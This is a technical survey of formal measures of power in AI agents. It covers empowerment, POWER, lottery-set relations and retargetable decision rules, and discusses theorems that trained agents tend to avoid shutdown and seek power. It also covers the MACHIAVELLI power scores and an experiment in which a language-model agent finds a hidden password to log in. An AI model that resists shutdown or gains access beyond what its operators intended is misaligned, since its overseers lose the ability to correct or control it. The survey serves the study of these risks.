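Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the idea, start from the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and have not worked out how a corkscrew might affect the rest of their lives. The proposed explanation is that people value being prepared, and empowerment puts a number on this:

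$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s).$$

The A's are the agent's next n actions, and Sₙ is the state after the last of them. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that someone who sees only Sₙ learns about the agent's actions. The maximum is taken across all probability distributions over sequences of n actions, so the formula measures the influence the agent could have, whatever it actually does.

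In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. In the candy graph with n = 2, the agent could be in three states from *start*, two from *wait* and one from *candy*. Their empowerment is therefore 1.58, 1 and 0 bits, and POWER ranks them in the same order. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and his co-authors found that five-step empowerment varied from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means the agent could be in 11 cells after starting from the worst-placed cell and 46 after starting from the best-placed.

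Empowerment's formula contains no rewards, so it avoids Oberman's objection that POWER mixes control with luck. Raising candy's reward under every goal leaves candy's empowerment at 0. An agent whose only action leads to chocolate or a hug on a coin toss also scores 0. A switched-off agent scores 0 too, which is more natural than the 1/2 it gets from POWER under uniform goals.

Noise can reduce empowerment more sharply than POWER. Suppose an agent in *wait* gets the option it didn't choose one time in ten. Its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, while its POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.633, so it keeps four fifths of its advantage in POWER over a switched-off agent. This is because empowerment depends on how well an observer could tell the agent's choices apart, while POWER depends on how much the agent gets of what it wants.

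Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Salge and colleagues describe a grid containing a box that the agent can push. If the agent perceives the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because it can bring about more results there that it can tell apart. If the agent doesn't perceive the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though its actions have the same effects in both cases. POWER similarly depends on the list of states.

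### Three counterexamples and a repair

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues use three small graphs to argue that empowerment can give counterintuitive results. One shows that it may never settle down as the horizon n grows. This graph has the same problem:

```
left ◄───► centre ◄───► right

The agent cannot stay in any state.
```

From *centre*, the agent is at *left* or *right* after any odd number of steps and back at *centre* after any even number. Its n-step empowerment is therefore 1 bit for odd n and 0 for even n, however large n becomes. The POWER of *centre* under uniform goals approaches 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

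Empowerment can't distinguish the other two graphs, which we can illustrate as bus networks. In the first, a traveller can go to the museum and then the inn, or to the beach and then the hostel, and stays at the last stop. In the second, the traveller can go from either sight to either place to stay. Both travellers have two possible locations after one or more steps, so their empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. Yet someone who wants to see the museum and live in the hostel can do both only in the second network. With γ at 0.5 and uniform goals, the first network has a POWER of 0.617 and the second has 0.667. The difference disappears as γ approaches 0 or 1, because then only one of the two stops matters.

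Turner and colleagues also object that the horizon is arbitrary and set without regard to the agent's discount rate. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the choice matters. An agent in a tiny room can score as well as one in an open field when n = 1. At n = 100, all cells in the maze score the same because the agent can reach every cell from every other. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. POWER is also the same in every cell of the maze for a perfectly patient agent, but it can still distinguish the cells at any lower γ.

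Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adjusted to handle their examples, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence on its whole path instead of on its final state. This change works for the bus networks. The first has two possible paths and the second has four, so their scores become 1 bit and 2 bits.

The repair depends on which paths are counted, though. Consider an agent in a room with two states, where it can stay or move at each step. Over 20 steps it has 2²⁰ possible paths, or 20 bits. An agent that can choose once among a thousand terminal states has only about 10 bits, although its POWER is higher (0.999 compared with 0.667). Turner and colleagues suggest counting only the paths of stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The agent in the room then has three paths, because it can stay, move once and stay there, or alternate forever.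 That gives it 1.58 bits, which puts the two agents in the same order as POWER does.

Empowerment researchers have developed their own versions along these lines. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the definition extends from final states to sequences of states. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) mentions a discounted form of the mutual information, which could replace the sharp cut-off at n. Someone would still have to choose the discount rate.

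*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) presents a version of empowerment that allows for feedback. The usual calculation assumes that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two buttons gives chocolate and which gives a hug, and the agent sees the result before pressing one. With a plan fixed in advance, the agent has no influence over what it gets, so its empowerment over the two steps is 0. If it can react to the toss, it has full control, and a calculation that allows for feedback gives 1 bit. POWER doesn't have this problem, because an agent following a policy chooses each action based on the current state.

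### Influence over things that don't matter

None of these repairs makes the measure account for goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows why this matters with an example in which an assistant robot decides which of a person's controls work. The person has one of four goals and three steps to achieve it.

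If the robot activates a board of seven switches, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. This allows 8³ = 512 different paths, or 9 bits of empowerment, measured over whole paths and with feedback. But the switches don't affect any of the four goals. If the robot activates the useful controls instead, the person can achieve any one of the four goals at any one of three steps, or do nothing. This allows only 13 paths, or 3.70 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore activate the switches, and the person couldn't achieve any of the goals.

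POWER avoids this mistake only if the modeller supplies suitable goals. If rewards depend only on the four outcomes the person might want, the useful controls give more POWER. But if goals are uniform over all states, each of the 128 arrangements of the switches counts as a separate outcome. A perfectly patient person then has a POWER of 128/129, or 0.99, with the switches and 5/6, or 0.83, with the useful controls. With uniform goals, POWER therefore ranks the switches above the useful controls, as empowerment does, but the modeller can use its goal distribution to specify that the switches don't matter.

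*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by how likely they would be to achieve each goal on an explicit list if they pursued it, given a model of how they actually behave. The formula raises each probability to an exponent greater than 1, adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. If k goals are certain to succeed when pursued and the others are impossible, the result is log₂ k, which is 2 bits for the person with the useful controls. Because the exponent is greater than 1, one certain goal counts for more than two goals that each have a 50% chance of success.

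Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared this measure with empowerment in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, five outcomes and eight actions. They set the exponent to 1 and assumed that the person always takes the best action. In these one-step problems, the measure then ranks states exactly as POWER does when each goal rewards a single outcome. Its rank correlation with empowerment was 0.58, meaning the two measures ranked roughly four in five pairs of states the same way. These environments favoured empowerment because every outcome was a possible goal, so there was nothing irrelevant to influence.

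### Resources spread over regions

In the 2016 model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent's power is its pool of resources. At each step, the agent divides the pool among the regions of its universe, and each action may change a region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and tries to maximise the sum of these scores.

In the Bit Universe example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent earns a point for every 1 in region A, which starts as 000, and doesn't care about region B, which also has three bits. Using only A, it can burn one bit to flip another and score 1. If it burns all three bits in B, it can flip every bit in A and score 3, so every optimal plan exploits B.

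Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that this holds generally. If an agent is indifferent to a region and could do better elsewhere with the net resources it can gain there, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is still true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the most it could lose there is less than what it would gain elsewhere. In the example, an agent would still burn bits in B if the most it could lose there was less than 2 points.

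The model makes three strong assumptions: regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, the agent's overall score is a sum of separate scores, and the agent always finds the best plan. It also leaves many comparisons of power open. A pool of resources that contains everything in another pool, and more, is at least as useful for every goal. But to compare a tank of fuel with a set of tools, we would have to know what the agent could do with each.

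### Sets of available lotteries

Tarsney compares what agents can do directly, without dividing the world into regions or resources. His agents face a decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy determines the probability of each outcome, and he calls the list of these probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney gives several definitions of "wider".

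With three outcomes, we can draw every possible lottery as a point in a triangle. At each corner one outcome is certain, and at the centre all three are equally likely. If we ignore delays, an agent in *candy* can reach only the candy corner. An agent in *wait* can reach any point on the edge between chocolate and hug, because it can also choose between them at random. An agent at *start* can reach any point in the triangle.

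The simplest relation is inclusion, by which one situation gives more power than another if its region contains all of the other's region and more. *Start* therefore gives more power than *wait* or candy, but inclusion doesn't rank *wait* against candy. According to Tarsney's Proposition 1, if a goal distribution meets the three conditions described earlier, an agent with a goal drawn from it is more likely to choose the situation with the larger region. Tarsney calls this strict convergence. Not every agent will choose that situation, because some gain nothing from the extra lotteries. Someone who wants chocolate is as well off in *wait* as at *start*, and Tarsney assumes that agents settle such ties at random.

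A stricter relation, interiority, requires the smaller region to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge. For example, suppose an agent can ask a machine for any of three outcomes. The machine delivers the requested outcome with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. A better machine delivers the requested outcome with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The lotteries available from the first machine form a small triangle inside the one formed by the second machine's lotteries, without touching its edge. Every agent does better with the second machine unless it is indifferent among all three outcomes, so Proposition 2 gives absolute convergence, meaning that a random agent chooses the better machine with probability 1.

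Agents would also take risks to get the better machine. Suppose an agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. The ordinary machine is worth 0.625 to it and the better one 0.925, so it would accept up to about a 32% chance of getting its worst outcome instead of the better machine. Proposition 2 implies that every agent that cares about the outcomes would accept some risk, though for some agents that risk is tiny.

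Tarsney argues that these relations cover several familiar instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. He accepts that real choices seldom fit either relation, since most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open.

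Permuted inclusion applies more widely because it lets us swap the names of outcomes before checking whether one region contains the other. If we swap candy with chocolate, candy's corner moves onto the edge available from *wait*, so *wait* gives more power. The copying argument behind the theorems of Turner and colleagues uses the same idea. Tarsney describes their work as the closest precedent for his own.

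The guarantee is weaker, however. Proposition 3 says only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation, which Tarsney calls weak convergence. He gives this example:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, option A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, option B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going up leaves only one lottery, which becomes option A if outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped. Going down offers both option A and option B, so it gives more power by permuted inclusion. But agents go up if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if they prefer outcome 2, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. Option B benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway. This benefit still raises the POWER of going down, which is 0.528 under uniform goals, compared with 0.500 for going up.

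Tarsney recovers strict convergence by requiring the smaller region, after the swap, to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge. Suppose an agent must choose between a fixed lottery (80% candy, 10% chocolate, 10% hug) and a machine that lets it set any probabilities as long as candy's is at most 50%. The fixed lottery lies outside the machine's region, but moves well inside it if we swap candy and chocolate. By Proposition 4, a random agent is more likely to choose the machine, because only agents who like candy best might prefer the fixed lottery.

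These relations account for delay only if the modeller includes it in the outcomes. In the earlier detour example, going north can lead to three final states, and going north-east can lead to two of those three. By inclusion, going north gives more power, and an agent with a random goal goes north two thirds of the time if it breaks ties with a coin toss. With discounting, as before, only a third of goals favour going north. If we treat arriving early and arriving late as separate outcomes, neither set of outcomes contains the other, so inclusion no longer ranks the two moves.

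### Pairs that no measure can settle

Tarsney's relations leave pairs like the earlier veto and boost unranked, and his negative result, Proposition 5, means that no complete ranking can reliably order them. POWER and empowerment both rank such pairs, but they can rank them differently, as a version with ten outcomes shows. With the veto, an agent rules out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. With the boost, it raises one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

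| | Veto | Boost | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 0.15 | 0.13 | 3.32 |
| POWER, uniform goals | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| POWER, one good outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| POWER, one bad outcome | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Inclusion, with or without swaps | unranked against boost | unranked against veto | above both |

The veto gives more empowerment and the boost gives more POWER with uniform goals, but absolute power is at least as good as either in every row. Tarsney concludes that predictions based on power are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power. Near-absolute power is enough, because small changes in the available lotteries change a situation's attractiveness only slightly. An agent may still decline such power if it would have to give up a lot to get it or if it already expects to do well. Tarsney thinks these predictions would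 be much less informative about AI systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have many rivals and seeking power is risky.

### Is the value of power trivial?

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that if power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then it is valuable by definition. He thinks this makes it uninteresting to say that power is useful, because free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them.

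Tarsney replies that Gallow is discussing a different notion. Gallow defines power relative to an agent's particular ends, so we can't tell what would give an agent power until we know what it wants. Tarsney's relations compare sets of lotteries without reference to any one agent's goal. The two notions can rank states differently. For an agent that wants only candy, the *candy* state gives more power over its own ends than *wait* does, although *wait* gives more power across goals. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but thinks they are informative because they show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks for power.

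This reply works better for some of his relations than for others. Inclusion does not distinguish gaining power from gaining a birthday candle, because an agent with a free candle can leave it in a drawer, so it keeps all its previous lotteries and may gain a few new ones. Interiority does distinguish them, because a candle doesn't help with every goal. The claim that agents seek POWER isn't trivial either, since it is false for most goals in the detour example.

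Gallow also considers defining power as having more options, a definition he attributes to Benson-Tilsen and Soares and to Turner and colleagues. He objects that more options may not be valuable at all, since they take more time to consider, and having more of them than other people can cause resentment. Tarsney's propositions remain true in such cases but no longer apply, because these drawbacks change the outcomes, so the larger set of options no longer includes everything the smaller one offered. POWER can count the resentment if the states include it, but its formula includes no penalty for the process of choosing a policy.

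### Comparing the measures

When only final outcomes matter, it is safest to start with inclusion, which means checking whether one situation offers every lottery that another does. If it does, its POWER is at least as high under every goal distribution, and its empowerment over final outcomes is also at least as high. If neither situation offers all of the other's lotteries, the modeller has to add information or accept that the pair is unranked. Oberman wants to measure how much power people lose, and finds both empowerment and a partial order insufficient, because empowerment has no connection to what people can attain by their own standards and a partial order cannot provide a single number for the loss.

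| Measure | What it needs | Where it fails to rank, or ranks oddly |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | States and transitions, a goal distribution, a discount rate | Ranks every pair, but can count luck as power, and its order can change with the goals |
| Empowerment | States or sensors, transitions, a horizon | Ranks every pair, but counts influence over things that matter to nobody and can miss choices made along the way |
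| Heitzig and Potham's measure | A list of goals, a model of the person's behaviour, an exponent | Leaves out any goal that is not on the list |
| Resource pools | A list of resources and what each makes possible | Cannot compare two pools unless one contains the other |
| Inclusion and interiority | The lotteries available in each situation | Leave most real choices unranked |
| Inclusion and interiority after swaps | The available lotteries, and goals that treat all outcomes alike | Leave the veto and the boost unranked, and inclusion after swaps can favour an option that agents choose only half the time |

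## Agents that plan or learn imperfectly

Nearly all of these measures describe what an agent could do if it always found the best course of action. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes gives surprising results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so your POWER includes the ability to win, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

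Suppose a kiosk sells a million scratch cards, one of which wins. The winner can buy any one of three things and keep it for good, while everyone else goes home for good. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of standing at the kiosk approaches 4/5 under uniform goals, because the right choice of card can lead to any of the four final states. Someone who picks a card at random averages 0.50000025. The figure of 4/5 applies only to someone who knows which card wins, such as the person who printed them.

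The problem here arises because the agent doesn't know which scratch card wins, while POWER assumes that it does. Chance alone wouldn't cause this problem. If the kiosk drew the winning number after the sale, instead of selling cards whose prizes are already fixed, every ticket would have the same one-in-a-million chance, and POWER itself would be 0.50000025.

### Power relative to what the agent can find

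Turner and colleagues repair this by replacing the optimal policy with a function, pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about for that goal. For γ below 1, POWER relative to pol is

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R(s',\gamma)\right],$$

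where s′ is the state that the agent reaches from s by following pol's policy for one step. The value at γ = 1 is a limit, as before. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

Their example has five terminal states:

```
start ───► left ────► 1 or 2
  │
  └──────► right ───► 3, 4 or 5

At start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right.
At left, half lead to 1 and half to 2.
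At right, one action leads to 3, one leads to 4, and all the rest lead to 5.
```

The number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The agent can practise in a simulator, but it begins by trying actions at random. It soon learns how to reach 1, 2 and 5, but will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to 3 and 4. Even with only a million actions, it would need to try about 350,000 random actions at *right* to have an even chance of finding one of them.

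Under uniform goals and in the limit of perfect patience, the scores are:

| What the agent knows | *start* | *left* | *right* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except how to reach 3 and 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The random agent ignores its goal, so it averages 1/2 everywhere. From *start*, an agent with partial knowledge can get the best of three final states, and an agent with full knowledge can get the best of five.

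Which move seeks power depends on what the agent knows. With partial knowledge, the agent can choose between 1 and 2 at *left* but can only end up in 5 at *right*. Going left therefore seeks power, since the agent's power is 2/3 at *left* and 1/2 at *right*. With full knowledge, going right seeks power, since the agent's power is 3/4 at *right* and 2/3 at *left*. Ordinary POWER always ranks *right* higher, even for an agent that could never use what makes *right* valuable.

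This is closer to the everyday notion of power. For example, an agent's power at *start* can rise from 1/2 to 5/6 through learning alone, without the agent moving or acquiring anything. Turner and colleagues conclude that limited agents gain power both by improving pol and by reaching states where their existing pol works well.

It also partly restores the idea that someone can gain power by a move that was always open to them. Suppose an agent knows what to do at *left* but picks its action at *start* at random. Its score at *start* is 7/12, the average of 2/3 and 1/2. If it happens to go to *left*, its score rises to 2/3, even though the action it took was certain to lead there. The junior official from the earlier example can now also have less power than the minister if he doesn't know how to become one.

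False beliefs can give an agent less power than a switched-off one. If an agent at *left* mixes up the actions that lead to 1 and 2, it always gets the worse of the two and averages 1/3. Shutdown still scores 1/2, which was the lowest possible score under the original definition with uniform goals.

The repair leaves out the value of learning. For the agent with partial knowledge, going right to search for the missing actions counts as giving up power, since its present pol only allows it to go to 5 from there. Yet if it found the action that leads to 3, its score at *start* would rise from 3/4 to 4/5. A modeller could include the agent's knowledge in the state, so that a successful search leads to a more powerful state, but this would enormously increase the number of states.

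### Decision rules that a parameter can redirect

Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model. They relax its optimality assumption differently from the appendix. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and ask what the rule does under most settings of that parameter.

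In the simplified Pac-Man example, the player either dies to a nearby ghost or survives and gets a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders put death first, so an agent that picks the best outcome survives under the other four. An agent that picks the worst outcome also survives under four. An agent that picks at random survives two thirds of the time, whatever the utilities are.

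Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from death to survival if some fixed rearrangement of its parameter turns every setting that favours death into one that favours survival. They prove that at least as many settings in each orbit (all the rearrangements of one setting) then favour survival as favour death. If n rearrangements do this and no two ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour survival. A rule that chooses death whatever its parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

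The theorem doesn't calculate POWER. The paper says that a trained policy seeks power when it goes to states with high average optimal value, and argues informally that such states usually give access to larger sets of outcomes. Power is therefore still judged by what an ideal agent could do from those states. The random Pac-Man player usually ends up on the side with more options, but the extra options don't benefit it, because its POWER relative to its own policy is 1/2 on either side.

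Predictions also depend on whether the parameter determines how the agent ranks first moves or final outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, the player has five possible first moves. If a rule chooses the move with the highest reward, at least four times as many reward settings favour one of the other moves as favour going down. If the player will die unless it goes down, it will usually die under a rule that ranks first moves, but usually go down and survive under one that ranks final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss this case, and regard retargetability over outcomes as more useful and more worrying than retargetability over first moves.

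Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to learning algorithms. DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change in the rewards for items can send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might also explore three neighbouring rooms, one of which contains a sword. If keys are worth more than swords, its agent can stay in the first room and take the key there. Swapping the two rewards sends it out to get the sword. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

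### Reward and the goals of trained agents

This argument assumes that the reward function reasonably describes what a trained agent wants. A footnote in the 2022 paper qualifies that assumption, citing an argument Turner made elsewhere that year. During training, reward determines how the algorithm adjusts the network. These adjustments affect how the agent behaves in new situations, but they do not ensure that it will seek reward in them.

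The point is disputed. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target. Thorstad cautions more generally that many arguments of this kind assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, which may not be obvious.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that an agent may learn a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. They consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

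Their theorem concerns an agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They make several simplifying assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal, which training picked at random from those that fit its behaviour.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future.
- From the new state, it cannot reach any state it visited in training.

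Swapping the rewards of states the agent never saw in training does not change the rewards it received, so the swapped goal is treated as one that training could equally well have produced. For each goal that favours shutdown, swapping the reward of shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep revisiting gives a goal that favours staying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside, which is 90% when n is nine.

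A state is suitable if the agent can expect more than one visit to it, after discounting. If the agent can stay there permanently, the state is suitable when it is at most 22 steps away for γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away for γ = 0.99.

Unlike in the 2021 model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Krakovna and Kramar do not calculate POWER, but under their convention the POWER of shutdown would be 0 instead of 1/2, because the formula leaves out the current state's reward and no reward comes after shutdown. This fits the intuition that shutdown removes all of an agent's power.

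The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that rewards can be swapped freely. Swapping works only if the agent could not have reached the unseen states during training. Otherwise a large reward in one of them could have led the agent to act differently, and the swapped goal would no longer fit its behaviour. Swapping also ignores how goals generalise. Krakovna and Kramar describe a goal as a set of favoured and disfavoured *features* of states, such as the presence of a coin. An agent that likes coins will like them in new levels too, but the proof gives equal weight to goals that reward coins in the old levels and arbitrary squares in the new ones.

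The same uncertainty affects pol. We can ask what policy a trained network would follow for a given goal only if we can give it that goal. One way is to retrain it with a different reward function, but the result then measures what the training process can produce, which is closer to the developers' power than to the existing agent's. Another is to state the goal in an instruction, as people do with language models. This tests the agent as it is, but a poor score might mean that it misunderstood the instruction or refused to follow it.

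### Scoring power in text games

In 2023, Pan and co-authors introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early attempt to measure power in learned agents. It consists of 134 text-based games, with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player chooses among written options. Annotations cover four sources of power: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power score is the sum of these quantities over a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs.

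The score requires no goal distribution because the designers listed in advance what counts as power, which is the kind of list Turner and Riggs wanted to do without. The score also measures, at least partly, effects the agent has already had, such as influence on others' well-being, rather than a capacity. Because the score is a sum over scenes, a longer playthrough can raise it, much as dividing a journey into more steps raised the sum of POWER along a path.

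Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared several agents on ten of the games, with the power score of a random player set to 100:

| Agent | Game points | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained to score points | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Trained to score points, with a penalty for harmful or power-seeking choices | 27.7 | 106.3 |
| Trained to score points, then steered away from such choices during play | 15.6 | 96.4 |
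| Language model | 12.8 | 101.0 |
| Language model with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 99.4 |

The agent trained only for points gained far more power than the random player, as Omohundro and Bostrom would lead us to expect. But it didn't need most of that power to score well. The agent trained with a penalty kept almost nine tenths of the improvement in points with only about a tenth of the extra power.

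The language model's low power score is much less informative. Mujtaba and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, which scored barely more points than the random player. An agent that cannot play the game would probably gain little power in it, whatever its goal.

### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured influence instead of a fixed list of resources. Ordinary empowerment is the greatest influence that an agent's actions could have on later states. Their *effective* empowerment is the influence that the agent's actions do have when it follows its own policy:

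$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;\,s_*\mid s_t)\right].$$

Here aₜ is the agent's action and s\* is a later state drawn at random, with the probability multiplied by γ for each further step into the future. A discount rate thus replaces the arbitrary horizon that Turner and colleagues objected to.

To estimate this from text, Song and colleagues convert each observation and action into a list of numbers. They then train networks to pick out which later observation followed a given moment, once with the agent's action and once without it. The more the action helps, the more influence it had. In small text versions of a grid maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

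Goals affect an agent's effective empowerment even though the formula doesn't include them. The researchers gave the agents many different tasks, such as reaching a randomly chosen square, and pooled the records. If an agent always had the same task and always made the same move in the same state, its action would add no information, and its effective empowerment would be 0 however skilled it was. In the candy graph, an agent in *wait* scores 1 bit if half of its tasks are to get chocolate and half are to get a hug, and 0 if they are all to get chocolate. The mix of tasks therefore partly serves as a goal distribution.

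An agent that tosses a coin in *wait* also scores 1 bit, although its POWER relative to its own policy is only 1/2, because effective empowerment does not measure whether the agent achieves its goals. In larger environments, an aimless agent's later moves tend to obscure the effects of its earlier ones, which helps distinguish it from a competent agent. Song and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, if rewards are spread uniformly over states, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward an agent obtains.

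In the experiments, effective empowerment mostly rose with ability. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the maze and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. The tests on simulated websites used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all much weaker than today's best models. In three of the four kinds of website, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94.

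In the exceptions, an agent's influence did not reflect its ability at the task. On the shopping site, empowerment and reward were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. On a copy of Reddit, Qwen scored high on empowerment because 40% of its attempts ended up on external websites, where it had plenty of influence but could not complete its task. In a set of customer-service tasks for a retailer, where all the models nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands and got a different error message for each.

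In an experiment on gaining access, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative figure to their approximation.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which don't give access by themselves.

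The researchers suggest using such estimates to notice when an agent gains more access than its operators intended, without listing every dangerous action beforehand. One could not tell from a high score why the agent logged in. In this experiment, it had to log in to reach its assigned tasks.

Song and colleagues check their estimates against an average reward, which is the quantity in these experiments closest to POWER relative to pol. In the maze, they put an agent in a position, give it randomly chosen destinations and average its discounted rewards. This average matches Definition C.1, apart from rescaling and the treatment of any reward for the starting square, where each goal rewards a single square and pol is the language model's response to its instructions. This method works in a maze because the researchers can list the possible destinations. On an open website, they have to write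 the tasks themselves or have a language model generate them, so the average depends on which tasks they include.

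## Environments with other agents: power to act and power over others

Turner and colleagues define POWER for a process with one agent. Other people or machines may be present, but in the model they are part of the environment, like the weather. If a second agent follows a fixed policy π_B, we can average over its actions to get the transition probabilities that the first agent faces:

$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_B(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

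Here b is the second agent's action, and P gives the probability of each next state given both agents' actions. We can then calculate POWER as usual. The result depends on what the second agent does, but not on what else that agent *could* do.

### Power to and power over

Political theorists call the ability to get something done "power to", and the ability to control or affect other people "power over". A driving licence gives its holder the power to drive, while a prison guard has power over prisoners. Under the political scientist Robert Dahl's well-known 1957 definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. POWER measures "power to", since it comes from the dispositional view.

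A small example shows what it leaves out. Ann is leaving the yard where she and Ben live, and can either lock the gate or leave it open. Either way, she then settles for good in one of two places. Ben can settle at home or, if the gate is open, in either of two other places. Each cares only about where they themselves end up, and has uniform goals over those places.

Ann's POWER is 2/3 whether or not she locks the gate. Ben's is 3/4 if the gate is open and 1/2 if it is locked. By Definition 5.6, Ann's two actions tie, although locking the gate takes away every choice Ben had.

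POWER can include control over other people if the agent's goals are about them. Suppose Ann stays at home and can permanently send Ben to any of the three places. If her goals depend on where Ben ends up, her POWER is 3/4, compared with 1/2 if she had no control over him. This is power over Ben in Dahl's sense. But Ann would have the same POWER if she were choosing a permanent place for a wardrobe, because the formula doesn't distinguish a person, who has options to lose, from an object.

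Li and Dennis (2023) measure power over others directly in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. They take the reward one agent expects if everyone follows their policies and subtract what it would expect if another agent acted to minimize that reward for one step. The difference is the other agent's power over it. If Ann's policy is to leave the gate open, her power over Ben is the reward he would lose if she locked it. Averaged over his goals, this is 1/4 per step, the same as the drop in his POWER.

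If Ann's policy is to lock the gate, however, her power over Ben is 0, because she is already harming him as much as she can. By this measure, a jailer who never opens the door has no power over the prisoner. The measure also ignores Ann's power to help Ben in ways she is not yet helping him. Li and Dennis wanted to protect teams of learning agents from a member that fails or turns hostile, and for that purpose it makes sense to measure what could still go wrong. They make no claim about how power ought to be defined.

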